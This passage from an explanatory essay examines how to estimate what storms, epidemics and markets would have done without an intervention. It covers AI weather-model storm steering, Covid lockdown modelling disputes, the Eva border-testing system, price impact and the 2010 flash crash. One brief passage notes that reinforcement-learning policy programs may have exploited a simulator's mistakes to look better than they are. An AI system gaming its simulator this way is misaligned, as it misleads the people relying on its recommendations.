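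The random sites are a valuable control because they show that almost any disturbance of this strength moves the storm somewhere. But with only five random draws, the targeted sites would come first out of six one time in six even if they were no better than random. The seeding recipe also releases more heat in moister air, so the sites did not all receive the same amount of heat. And each shift is the difference between a single nudged run and a single un-nudged run, so it is impossible to tell how much the shift would change with a slightly different starting state.

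The paper also reports that disturbances in the North Pacific, at least 5,400 kilometres away, displaced Sandy by 223 kilometres in the same step that the team applied them, and by 616.6 kilometres a day later. To reach Sandy within even one of Aurora's six-hour steps, their influence would have had to travel at least 900 kilometres an hour, far faster than the jet stream. A revision in June dropped this result, corrected the map of sensitive places and put the targeted shift at 360.7 kilometres.

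### The best of a hundred useless nudges

Huang and colleagues propose showing that a real intervention worked by comparing large sets of simulations with and without the nudge. Using many runs greatly reduces the effect of chance differences between them. If the landfall points of a nudged and an un-nudged run typically differ by 200 kilometres by chance, averaging over 400 pairs reduces the chance error to 200/√400, or 10 kilometres. But, as in attribution studies, extra runs don't reduce the model's own errors.

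Searching for the best nudge makes such errors worse. In an invented example, an optimizer tests 100 nudges that on average do nothing. The model's estimate of each nudge's effect has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 kilometres. The highest of 100 draws from this distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best nudge appears to move the storm about 125 kilometres in the right direction.

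The proposed comparison will expose the mistake if the 50 kilometres arose because the optimizer judged each nudge from too few simulations, since a fresh ensemble will bring the estimate back towards zero. It won't expose the mistake if the model responds wrongly to that particular nudge. The 125 kilometres will then remain even after 10,000 runs, and the narrow margin of error will make the result look more reliable than it is.

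Checking an intervention with a second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. If the two models' errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, then when the first model predicts an effect that does not exist, the second will on average predict one 60 percent as large.

| Useless nudges tested | Apparent shift of the best one (km) | Shift in a second model, unrelated errors (km) | Shift in a second model, correlation 0.6 (km) |
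|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 87 | 0 | 52 |
| 100 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| 300 | 144 | 0 | 86 |

Real nudges would vary in their effects, but the selected one would still look stronger than it is. If the true effects of the 100 candidates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 kilometres, the candidate that looks best appears to move the storm by 135 kilometres but really moves it by about 19.

The Sandy paper describes a survey in which researchers disturbed the simulated atmosphere at 50 points across the Pacific, one at a time. On average Sandy's track moved by no more than about 30 kilometres, but disturbing the most effective point moved it by about 160. Some of that difference may be real sensitivity, but there is no way to know how much without a new test of that point.

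### What AI weather models leave out

AI weather models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small disturbances, the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the cause using a simplified atmosphere, in which eight slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small motions. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail removed. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well, but small errors grew slowly in their forecasts. Those trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

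The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, an AI model that comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but small errors grow slowly in it. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grow in a way much closer to how they grow in a physics-based model, but the forecasts are useful for only two days.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore regard the missing detail as an advantage for forecasting. An AI model can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without inheriting the errors that spread from the small ones. They consider the missing detail a fault when the goal is to represent the physics of error growth. They add that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics-based model, since physics-based models also have shortcomings.

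Aurora, the model in which the team steered Sandy, also lacks the butterfly effect. This probably matters little for a nudge as strong as theirs, because large disturbances grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. It matters much more for the smaller nudges an aircraft could deliver. Suppose an operator seeds a few clouds, a storm floods a town a week later, and an AI model's simulations with and without the seeding place the storm only five kilometres apart. The operator could cite this as proof that the flood would have happened anyway. In the real atmosphere, the two storms may have diverged completely by then, so the seeding may well have been a but-for cause of the flood, even if it left the flood's probability unchanged.

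The fault also makes a model's forecast of the storm without the nudge look too certain. If errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, each tenfold improvement in the starting data adds the same number of days to the forecast. With a real butterfly effect, each improvement adds fewer days than the last. So when an investigator gives an AI model better starting data, the range of storms it predicts without the nudge will narrow more than it should.

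### How well the models forecast extremes

A model's ordinary forecasting record is the relevant evidence of how well it can predict what a storm would do without intervention, and AI models forecast cyclones very well. Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that for storms from 2023 to 2025, the AI model WeatherNext Cyclones predicted track, strength and size as accurately as leading operational models did in forecasts made at least a day later.

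Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather. A 2026 study led by Zhongwei Zhang found that AI models underestimate how often records are broken, and by how much, compared with a physics-based model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that such studies mostly compared different kinds of forecast. An AI model that gives a single forecast is usually designed to predict the average of the possible futures, which smooths out extremes, while a single physics-based run shows one possible future.

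Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of record highs were hotter than every simulation in the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble. The share was 9 to 17 percent for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for another, WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9 to 16 percent, so simple bias explains much of its deficit on this measure. The AI ensembles still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also penalise false alarms.

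Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which finds that the ranking of single forecasts depends on the score. The physics-based model tends to score better when researchers look only at occasions when a record was broken, while the AI models generally score better when all occasions are included. Most of the AI models' errors on extremes are misses, and most of the physics-based model's are false alarms.

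An inquiry that begins after a flood is likely to make the same mistake as an evaluation restricted to record-breaking events. If investigators prefer whichever model best predicted the flood, they will favour one that predicts floods too often. Its estimate of p0, the probability of the flood without the nudge, will then be too high, which helps the operator. A model that predicts too few floods will make p0 too low. In 2022, records were 1.48 times as common as the uncorrected physics-based ensemble implied three days ahead, and 0.97 times as common as WeatherNext 2 implied. If the true risk of a record were 30 percent, a model with the physics-based ensemble's bias would put it at about 20 percent, and a nudge that had no effect would seem to have added about ten percentage points.

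Even the number of record-breaking cases in 2022 depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues counted about 623,000 in one standard reconstruction of the weather and 796,000 in another, with only 317,000 in common. The AI ensembles' advantage on records was inconsistent when measured against the first reconstruction, though readings from weather stations supported it. An event definition therefore has to specify the dataset as well as the threshold. The study covers only heat and leaves open whether AI models can forecast cyclones and extreme rain beyond anything in the historical record.

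### Testing the nudge outside the model that designed it

An AI model that forecasts natural weather well may still get the effect of a nudge wrong, particularly if the nudge is unlike anything in its training data. An AI ensemble may well give the best estimate of what the storm would do without the nudge, but the estimate of the nudge's effect also needs to be tested in a physics-based model.

Before that test, the operator should commit to the nudge and the event definition and disclose how many candidates the optimizer tried. Someone else should then run the simulations from starting states that the search never used. If the operator changes the nudge after seeing the results, the test has become part of the search, and the new nudge needs a fresh ensemble.

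Testing an intervention in a second AI model is not enough to check it. Ueyama and colleagues tried their GenCast disturbances in GraphCast, an AI model of a different design. The disturbances reduced the rain in examples from India and Brazil, and partly reduced it in one from Japan. But the adversarial attack, which the researchers regard as a way of exploiting a model's quirks, also reduced the rain in India and Brazil. AI models that learn from similar data may share some of those quirks.

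Ueyama and colleagues have not yet run the test in a physics-based model, which they say is hard to do. Such a model needs temperature, pressure and wind to be in balance, and a disturbance that upsets the balance may quickly die away. A nudge could therefore fail simply because it was added crudely. A fairer test would add the heat and moisture gradually, at the rate the aircraft would deliver them.

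*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used the AI model FuXi to find the disturbances that would most change five-day forecasts of 12 tropical cyclones. These disturbances also grew strongly in a physics-based model, which is good evidence that AI models can find places where the atmosphere is sensitive. To steer a storm, a disturbance must also push it in the intended direction.

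Comparing a designed nudge with random nudges of equal energy can test whether the design matters. The investigator should match the heat added, and score each nudge by how much it reduces the chance of the storm hitting the city rather than by how far it moves the storm, since a storm can move a long way in the wrong direction. With 99 random nudges for comparison, a designed nudge that was no better than random would come first only one time in 100. If the designed nudge beats the random ones in the AI model but not in the physics-based one, the overseer should treat it as unproven.

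Investigators should use the same simulations to estimate the risk with and without the nudge everywhere the storm could go. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions could create winners and losers across national borders. Small increases in risk take many simulations to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a town's flood risk has doubled from 1 to 2 percent, an investigator needs about 2,300 independent simulations with the nudge and as many without. AI models can easily produce that many, so investigators can use them to find places that might be at risk, and use the physics-based model only to examine those places more closely.

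Checking many places brings back the selection effect. If an investigator tests 200 districts at the usual 5 percent level, about ten will show a change in risk even if the nudge does nothing. Repeating the test with a fresh ensemble can rule out most of these false alarms. The test can still miss real harm in a district if there were too few simulations to detect it, so the operator should also have to report the smallest increase in risk that the test could have found.

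## Estimating what an epidemic would have done

Nobody has equations for how frightened people behave, as physicists do for storms. A baseline for an epidemic therefore depends heavily on assumptions about what people would have done if the optimizer, or the government it advises, had not acted. Researchers have worked hardest on this problem for the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020, and they still disagree.

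### Why the baseline is fragile

If cases double every three days, they double 20 times in 60 days. If the investigator's growth rate is 10 percent too high, the simulated cases double 22 times, and the baseline ends up four times too large. Unlike an error in the starting count, this error compounds until the epidemic starts to run out of people to infect.

Errors of this size are normal. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated in retrospect that cases had doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. Over 60 days of growth, the two ends of that range give case counts that differ by a factor of 3.8.

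People also change their behaviour without being told to. In an invented example, each infected person infects three others over five days, so one case leads to 729 new infections in the sixth round, a month later. If people choose to avoid a third of their contacts, each case infects two others, and the sixth round has 64 new infections. An investigator who ignored this caution would make the baseline about 11 times too high and credit the optimizer with preventing infections that people had avoided by themselves, perhaps because they had read its forecast.

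### Transmission models with the measure removed

The most common method is to fit a model of transmission to the epidemic that happened, then run it again without the measure. In a simple version, the number of new infections on day t is

I_t = R_t × Σ g_s × I_(t−s),

where g_s is the share of onward infections that happen s days after a person catches the disease, and R_t is the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows while R_t is above 1 and shrinks while it is below. The model then explains R_t by the measures in force,

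R_t = R_0 × f_1 × f_2 × …,

with one factor f for each measure. A factor of 0.8 means that the measure cuts transmission by 20 percent. To remove a measure, the investigator sets its factor to 1. The method assumes that the listed measures account for every change in R_t, so any fall that people brought about by themselves counts as an effect of some measure.

A team at Imperial College London fitted a model of this kind to deaths in 11 European countries. *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) described an early version, and a paper in *Nature* followed in June 2020. It covered five measures: advice to keep a distance, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events and full lockdown. According to *The coronavirus response*, the paper estimated that the measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths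 (2.8 to 3.5 million) and that lockdown had cut transmission by 81 percent (75 to 87). The Belgian state used the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

The 3.1 million is the difference in deaths between the actual epidemic and one in which R_t stayed at its starting value. This comparison assumes that people in Europe would not have become more careful as hospitals filled. The *Nature* paper acknowledged that this overstates how many people would have died without the measures. The narrow range around the figure does not account for this overstatement, because it reflects only the uncertainty within the model.

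### The dispute over how much lockdown did

A sharper argument was about how much of the credit the model gave to lockdown. The model assumed that each measure had the same proportional effect in every country, except that the last measure a country introduced could have an extra effect there. The last measure was lockdown in ten countries and a ban on public events in Sweden, which never locked down.

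Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the original code, which estimated that the ban on events had cut transmission by 71 percent in Sweden but by less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. They suspected that the model was attributing the fall in transmission to whichever measure came last, and they tested this by changing how the measures were defined. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, so one can reasonably date the ban to either day. It moved older pupils and students online but kept primary schools open, so one can reasonably count the schools as closed or open. Depending on these choices, the last measure was the ban, the school closures or the advice to keep a distance, and the model attributed most of the fall to the last measure each time.

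The measures came within days of one another, and deaths follow infections by weeks, so many ways of dividing the credit among the measures fit the data about equally well. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses the term "practical identifiability" for the ability to distinguish between such possibilities using noisy data. When the data are not enough to do this, the credit each measure gets depends on the assumptions.

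The statistician Simon Wood found other assumptions that favoured lockdown. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood points out that the model let R_t change only when policy changed, and assumed a few large changes were more likely than several small ones. If transmission fell gradually through March, such a model would tend to show the decline as one large drop on the day of the lockdown. Wood's own analysis suggested that fatal infections were already declining before the UK locked down. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood calls it "particularly insidious" that the model also held R_t constant after lockdown.

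Flaxman and colleagues replied to Soltesz and colleagues in the same issue. They wrote that their main conclusion was that the measures together had brought R_t below 1. They agreed that they could not separate the effects of the individual measures, except to find that lockdown had a stronger effect than the others. Their first version used data only up to 28 March, and they had added country-specific effects because later data showed larger differences between countries.

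That is a good reason to make the model more flexible, but it does not answer the objection, because the Swedish test casts doubt on the exception they made for lockdown. Soltesz and colleagues accept that the measures "indisputably" helped to reduce the spread. The evidence supports a large combined effect of the measures and people's own caution, but it does not establish how much of that effect was due to lockdown.

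### Comparing before and after

An interrupted time series needs no theory of transmission. The investigator fits a trend to the period before the measure and extends it as the baseline. Because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a suitable equation is

ln(cases on day t) = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − t₀),

where D is 0 before the measure takes effect on day t₀ and 1 afterwards. The baseline is a + b × t, c is a sudden jump, and d is the change in the growth rate. The method assumes that growth would have continued at the same rate and that nothing else changed at about the same time.

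A sudden change in case counts when a measure begins is suspicious, because people infected before the measure keep falling ill after it. Such a jump may mean that testing changed. In *BMJ update* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman raised concerns about the fit of such a model and about who gets tested. The researchers replied that their model allowed for a jump but that they had focused on the slope.

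Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used a related method for England and estimated from the data when growth changed. Confirmed cases grew by about 21 percent a day until 20–23 March and by about 6 percent a day until 3–7 April, then shrank by about 4 percent a day. They attributed the first change to the voluntary distancing that began on 17 March and the second to the lockdown that began on 24 March. In their model, moving both changes a week earlier reduced cases by 74 percent and deaths by about 34,000 up to 1 June.

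Nearly all of this result comes from the growth rate of 21 percent a day. At that rate, cases multiply by 3.8 in seven days, so removing seven days of growth leaves 26 percent of the cases.

The timing also makes it uncertain that the voluntary measures caused the first slowdown. Growth slowed three to six days after those measures, but slowed again only 10 to 14 days after the lockdown. If infections took equally long to show up in the test results both times, the first slowdown began between 7 and 13 March, before the voluntary measures. If people had already become careful by themselves, announcing the measures a week earlier would not necessarily have made them careful a week sooner. Alternatively, the lockdown's effect may have taken longer to show because the virus kept spreading within households.

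### The UK Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government should have locked down a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* said that "modelling shows" the delay resulted in about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths".

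The figure came from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a detailed transmission model to deaths, hospital records, test results and antibody surveys from England's seven health-service regions. In their simulation, an earlier lockdown reduced deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 percent interval of 15,900 to 38,400. That interval corresponds to about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved. Locking down a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800.

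Critics objected soon after the report appeared. UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 percent on average. An average over many lockdowns is little help in judging the timing of one, because a week's delay more than triples infections when they double every four days. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported a better objection from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who said the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact.

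The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation largely agreed about the wording. In a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" that deaths "would have been reduced" by 48 percent, though it did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. The regulator had also asked Ferguson what the model had simulated. The simulation had moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, but the summary attributed the whole reduction in deaths to the lockdown.

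The mistake about the scenario is more serious than the choice of verb when judging an intervention. By a rough calculation from Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, moving only the lockdown earlier would have reduced cases by between a third and two-fifths, about half as much as moving both the lockdown and the voluntary restrictions. The Inquiry found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, so it matters which of the two measures would have saved the lives.

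In the Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive and announced stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. But Connah wrote that the point about the voluntary measures "does not change the position", because the finding rested on all the evidence and the published study had not made its scenario clear. The wider evidence may well support an earlier lockdown, but 23,000 is still not an estimate of what the lockdown alone would have achieved.

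The range from a single model is also too narrow. Arnold and colleagues moved the same two sets of measures by one week, as Knock and colleagues had, and estimated 34,000 fewer deaths. That is just above the top of Knock and colleagues' range, although the two studies used different data and end dates. Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help. In a critique of the Knock model, Wood notes that even its simplest version has 684 states per region, and that every added detail brings assumptions that are harder to check.

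### Comparison regions and spillover

Investigators can also build a baseline from places that did not take the measure. A single region is rarely a close match, so economists developed the synthetic control, a weighted mix of several untreated regions. The investigator chooses weights that make the mix closely follow the treated region before the measure, then uses the mix's later course as the baseline. This assumes that the mix and the treated region would have kept moving together without the measure. To check the result, the investigator repeats the exercise for each untreated region as if it had taken the measure. If the gaps between these regions and their baselines are often as large as the treated region's gap, that gap is weak evidence that the measure had an effect.

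Exponential growth can easily distort an estimate based on the average of several comparison regions. Suppose that, without intervention, cases in the treated region would have doubled every six days, while cases in two comparison regions double every four and every 12 days. All three start at 100 cases a day. After 24 days, the treated region would have had 1,600 cases a day, and the comparison regions have 6,400 and 400. The average of the two is 3,400, so a useless measure would appear to have more than halved the cases. Averaging the logarithms of the two counts and converting back gives the correct 1,600.

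Costa, Rohleder and Bozorgmehr (2024) compared 32 European countries in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence and deaths*. Such comparisons are difficult because governments often act when they expect a severe outbreak. The places with the strictest measures may therefore have the most deaths even if the measures work, just as the most dangerous storms would be nudged the most.

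Infections also cross borders. Suppose two neighbouring regions would each have had 1,000 cases, and a measure in one of them cuts its cases to 600. Fewer infected people travel next door, so the neighbour has 900 cases. Comparing the two regions shows a reduction of 33 percent, when the true reduction is 40 percent. If people instead drive to the neighbour's open bars and raise its cases to 1,100, the measure seems to have cut cases by 45 percent. Either way, the comparison also leaves out the measure's effect on the neighbour. Using more distant regions reduces the bias, but they may be less similar to the region with the measure.

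Transmission models can represent travel between regions, but many leave it out. Knock and colleagues simulated each English region separately, reasoning that most movement happens within regions.

### Eva, a system that kept its own comparison

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only some of them. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani et al., 2021) describes Eva, the system that decided whom to test. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* calls Eva's use at 40 border points "astoundingly impressive".

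Travellers filled in a form before they arrived. Eva grouped them by origin, age and sex, and used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each group. It then divided the available tests among the groups with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose value is uncertain. Most tests went to groups with high estimated infection rates, but some went to groups with little data, because infection could have risen in them unnoticed. Results took about two days, so the algorithm also counted tests still in the laboratory, to avoid testing the same uncertain group too often.

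Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based only on countries' published epidemic figures.

An invented example shows how they could estimate the first figure without a separate random trial, using a calculation equivalent to inverse-probability weighting. Of 10,000 travellers, 2,000 belong to a high-risk group and 8,000 to a low-risk group. Eva assigns 600 tests to the high-risk group, which find 12 infections, and 400 to the low-risk group, which find one. The infection rates are therefore about 2 percent and 0.25 percent. If the same 1,000 tests had been assigned at random, about 200 would have gone to the high-risk group and 800 to the low-risk group, and they would have found about six infections. Eva found roughly twice as many.

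If Eva had tested nobody from the low-risk group, there would have been no way to estimate how many infections random testing would have found there. The tests used for exploring therefore also provided the evidence for judging the system. That evidence can still be thin, since one more infection in the low-risk group would have raised the estimate for random testing to about eight infections and lowered Eva's advantage to 1.75.

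Eva was also easier to evaluate than a lockdown because a test does not change whether the traveller is already infected, so the comparison needed no simulated epidemic. But without one, the figure of 1.85 measures only infections found at the border, not how many infections or deaths Eva prevented in Greece.

AI systems that recommend policies for whole populations have no comparable record. The same 2025 review found no government that made decisions such as lockdowns solely by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The studies it covers report that such programs beat human experts, but mostly in simulations, some with millions of simulated people. An earlier study, *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic*, trained a program that recommended acting even before a country's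 first local case. Acting early may be good advice, but, as with nudges found in a weather model, the program may have exploited the simulator's mistakes, such as wrong assumptions about how people behave.

### Which method to try first

An evaluator should first look for decisions that the system can make partly at random, such as how to allocate tests, vaccines or inspectors. Measures that cover a whole region could start in different regions in random order, with enough time between starts to avoid the bunching that undermined the European studies. Delay is harmful while cases are doubling, so staggered starts suit measures whose benefit is doubtful or that cannot start everywhere at once. The estimate becomes unreliable if the system hardly ever picks some groups, or if many people travel between regions that start at different times.

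When a measure was not assigned at random, the next choice is to compare the treated region with a mix of other regions, because they experienced the same season, news and new variants. An evaluator should distrust the result if the mix tracked the treated region poorly before the measure, if dropping one region changes the answer, or if the estimated effect changes when the comparison regions are farther away.

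If every region acted at once, an evaluator can still use an interrupted time series. It works best over a few weeks, before small errors in the growth rate compound. The evaluator should estimate the date of the change from the data, since a slowdown that began before the measure could have affected the data must have another cause. A change in testing at about the same time also makes the result less certain, and hospital admissions can help the evaluator check for it.

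Transmission models rank last among methods for deciding which measure deserves credit, but only they can estimate outcomes months ahead or under a policy that nobody tried. The evaluator should run several. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020) ran sensitivity tests on eight model structures, including the one from Flaxman and colleagues. At least one model should allow transmission to fall without any measure. If the optimizer's estimated effect is much smaller in that model than in the others, or if redefining a measure shifts the effect elsewhere, the data do not establish what the optimizer achieved.

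## Estimating what a market would have done

Markets produce far more data than epidemics do, but recorded prices include the effects of the trades being evaluated. To judge a purchase, an evaluator needs to know what the price would have been if the optimizer had not traded.

### How an order moves the price

Buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down, an effect called price impact. One explanation is that other traders suspect the buyer or seller knows something, and another is that the market reacts mechanically to the flow of orders, with information playing little role. These explanations imply different baselines for what the price would have done without a purchase. If the buyer did know something, the price would have risen anyway once the news came out, and the purchase only made it rise sooner. If the reaction is mechanical, the price would have stayed where it was.

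On average, an order for Q shares moves the price by about

Y × σ × √(Q/V),

where σ is the typical size of a day's price change, V is the number of shares traded in a day, and Y is a constant not far from 1. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) found this square-root law throughout the Tokyo stock exchange. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found it in Apple's shares, with Y at about 0.7, or half that after a correction for the way the study pieced orders together from anonymous data. With Y at 0.7, an order for 1 percent of a day's volume, in a share that typically moves 2 percent a day, shifts the price by 0.14 percent. An order four times as large shifts it by only twice as much.

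Researchers disagree about why the square-root law holds, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025). *The "double" square-root law* (2025) favours the mechanical explanation. Using Tokyo data that identify each trader, it found that the law already holds for the small pieces into which traders split a large order, and that the impact of each piece then fades.

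### What a trade costs the trader

Firms usually judge a trade by its implementation shortfall, a measure that *Effective Trade Execution* (2012) traces to Perold in 1988. It compares the prices the trader paid with the market price when the order arrived. In the version that *Same Book, Different Fills* (2026) uses, the shortfall on a purchase is

10,000 × (A − P_0) / P_0.

P_0 is the price on arrival and A is the average price paid for the whole order, including any shares not yet bought by the deadline, which the trader must then buy at the market price. Multiplying by 10,000 converts the result to basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

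Suppose a trader has to buy 10,000 shares priced at $100 when the order arrives. The trader buys 8,000 at an average of $100.05 and the last 2,000 at $100.20. The average for the whole order is $100.08, so the shortfall is 8 basis points. Counting only the first 8,000 shares would give a shortfall of 5 basis points, and would reward traders who buy the easy part of an order and abandon the rest.

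Some firms instead compare the trade with the average price of everyone's trades over the same period, but a large order moves that average too. A buyer who did all the buying in a market would pay exactly the average price, however far the purchases had driven it up. *Bayesian Trading Cost Analysis and Ranking of Broker Algorithms* (2019) treats this benchmark as secondary for a similar reason, which is that matching the average means average execution, not the best.

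Using the arrival price as a baseline also assumes that the price would otherwise have stood still. A share that moves 2 percent a day moves about 0.8 percent in an hour even without the order, several times the 0.14 percent in the example above. Averaging over many orders removes this noise but not bias. An optimizer that buys when it predicts a rise will pay more than the arrival price even if its purchases have no impact.

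Random assignment solves that problem when the question is which of two methods trades better. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, analysed about 2,270 orders that the hedge fund AHL placed in ten stock-index futures markets in 2016. AHL randomly assigned each order within a set range of sizes to either a human trader or an algorithm. One method cost 0.55 basis points on average and the other 1.60. After weighting for unequal odds of assignment, the estimated difference was 1.1 basis points, with a p-value of 0.010. Only two of the ten markets individually showed a significant difference. The cheaper method generally took about three times as long, and AHL did not disclose whether it was the human or the algorithm.

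The method used for one order had little detectable effect on the cost of the next, so AHL could randomise each order separately instead of using the long blocks of a switchback trial. Other firms use "algo wheels", programs that divide orders among brokers' algorithms. If costs vary by 78 basis points from one order to the next, a wheel needs about 3,800 orders per algorithm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 basis points. *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost* (2024) reduces this noise by giving more weight to price changes early in an order, when impact is strongest.

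### Why a cheap trade can still do harm

Implementation shortfall counts only the trader's own shares, so it leaves out the losses of other investors if a sale frightens them into selling. Randomising between two algorithms does not reveal this harm either, because the comparison shows no difference if both make the market equally fragile. A few thousand ordinary orders also provide little evidence about a crash that might come once in ten years.

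A trader can even lower the shortfall by doing harm. In spoofing, a trader places large orders that they intend to cancel before anyone accepts them. Fake sell orders make other people think the price is about to fall, so they sell, and the spoofer buys from them at the lower price. The purchase looks excellent when measured from the price before the fake orders.

### Event studies

Economists use an event study to estimate the effect of an event on the price itself. They first choose an estimation window, often some months before the event, and use it to learn how the share normally moves with the market:

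expected return = α + β × market return.

The abnormal return is the actual return during the event window minus the expected return, which is estimated from a separate window. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* explains that the two windows must not overlap, because the event would otherwise distort the estimate.

Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2. On the day an optimizer sells, the market falls 1 percent and the share falls 4.2 percent. The expected return is −1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −3 percent. If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2 percent, this one is 1.5 standard deviations below zero. Noise alone would produce a move at least this large, up or down, about 13 percent of the time. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard deviations, so the fall is too small to distinguish from noise.

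A longer window makes this worse because it adds noise and includes more unrelated news. Over five days, the noise grows to 2 × √5, or about 4.5 percent, so the ratio for the same 3 percent fall drops to 0.67.

A result that falls short of the threshold does not show that the optimizer had no effect. If its sale lowered the price by 3 percent, a one-day study would detect the effect only about a third of the time. The studies that detected it would estimate an average fall of 5.2 percent, exaggerating the effect as small cloud-seeding trials do. Brav and Heaton warn in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* that this exaggeration inflates damages in court, and recommend that litigants report how likely their study was to detect a real effect.

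The method works much better for the purpose economists designed it for. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out that academics average over many firms or events, while lawsuits usually concern individual events at one firm. Averaging 100 unrelated sales would reduce the noise from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. That could establish that the optimizer's sales lower prices on average, but it would be weaker evidence about the particular sale in dispute. Fisch and Gelbach (2021), in *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation*, add that expert witnesses took the 95 percent threshold from academic research, and that it does not match legal standards of proof.

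When an optimizer trades on news, no threshold can separate the effect of its trades from the effect of the news. If it sells because a company has reported poor earnings, the abnormal return combines the effects of the sale and the earnings. Brav and Heaton think some courts have unrealistic expectations of how well anyone can separate the causes of such a fall.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

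On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, fell 5 percent in about five minutes and recovered within the next ten or so. An event study using daily returns would miss this crash, because the E-mini was down about 3 percent both before it and at the end of the day. Yet the crash caused harm, because shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent and over 20,000 trades, many of them orders from small investors, went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

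The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes them at length. At 2:32 p.m., in a nervous market, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion as a hedge. Its algorithm targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Such a rule can create feedback, because the algorithm sells faster when others trade more. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' standing orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

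Newspapers identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. The firm replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010). Its order was about 1.5 percent of the day's volume. Whether an order that size is enough to cause a 5 percent fall depends on the model of price impact. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2012) compares the conventional estimate with one from Kyle and Obizhaeva's own theory, in which time effectively runs faster in busier markets. If time runs 225 times as fast for index futures as for a typical share, selling 5 percent of one day's volume in futures is like selling 5 percent of the share's volume every day for 225 days.

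| Assumption about the order | Predicted fall |
|---|---|
| Selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by 1% | 0.03% |
| Square-root law with Y = 1 | 0.13% |
| Kyle and Obizhaeva's theory, normal speed | 0.61% |
| The same, with impact proportional to speed | about 9% |
| Actual fall | 5.12% |

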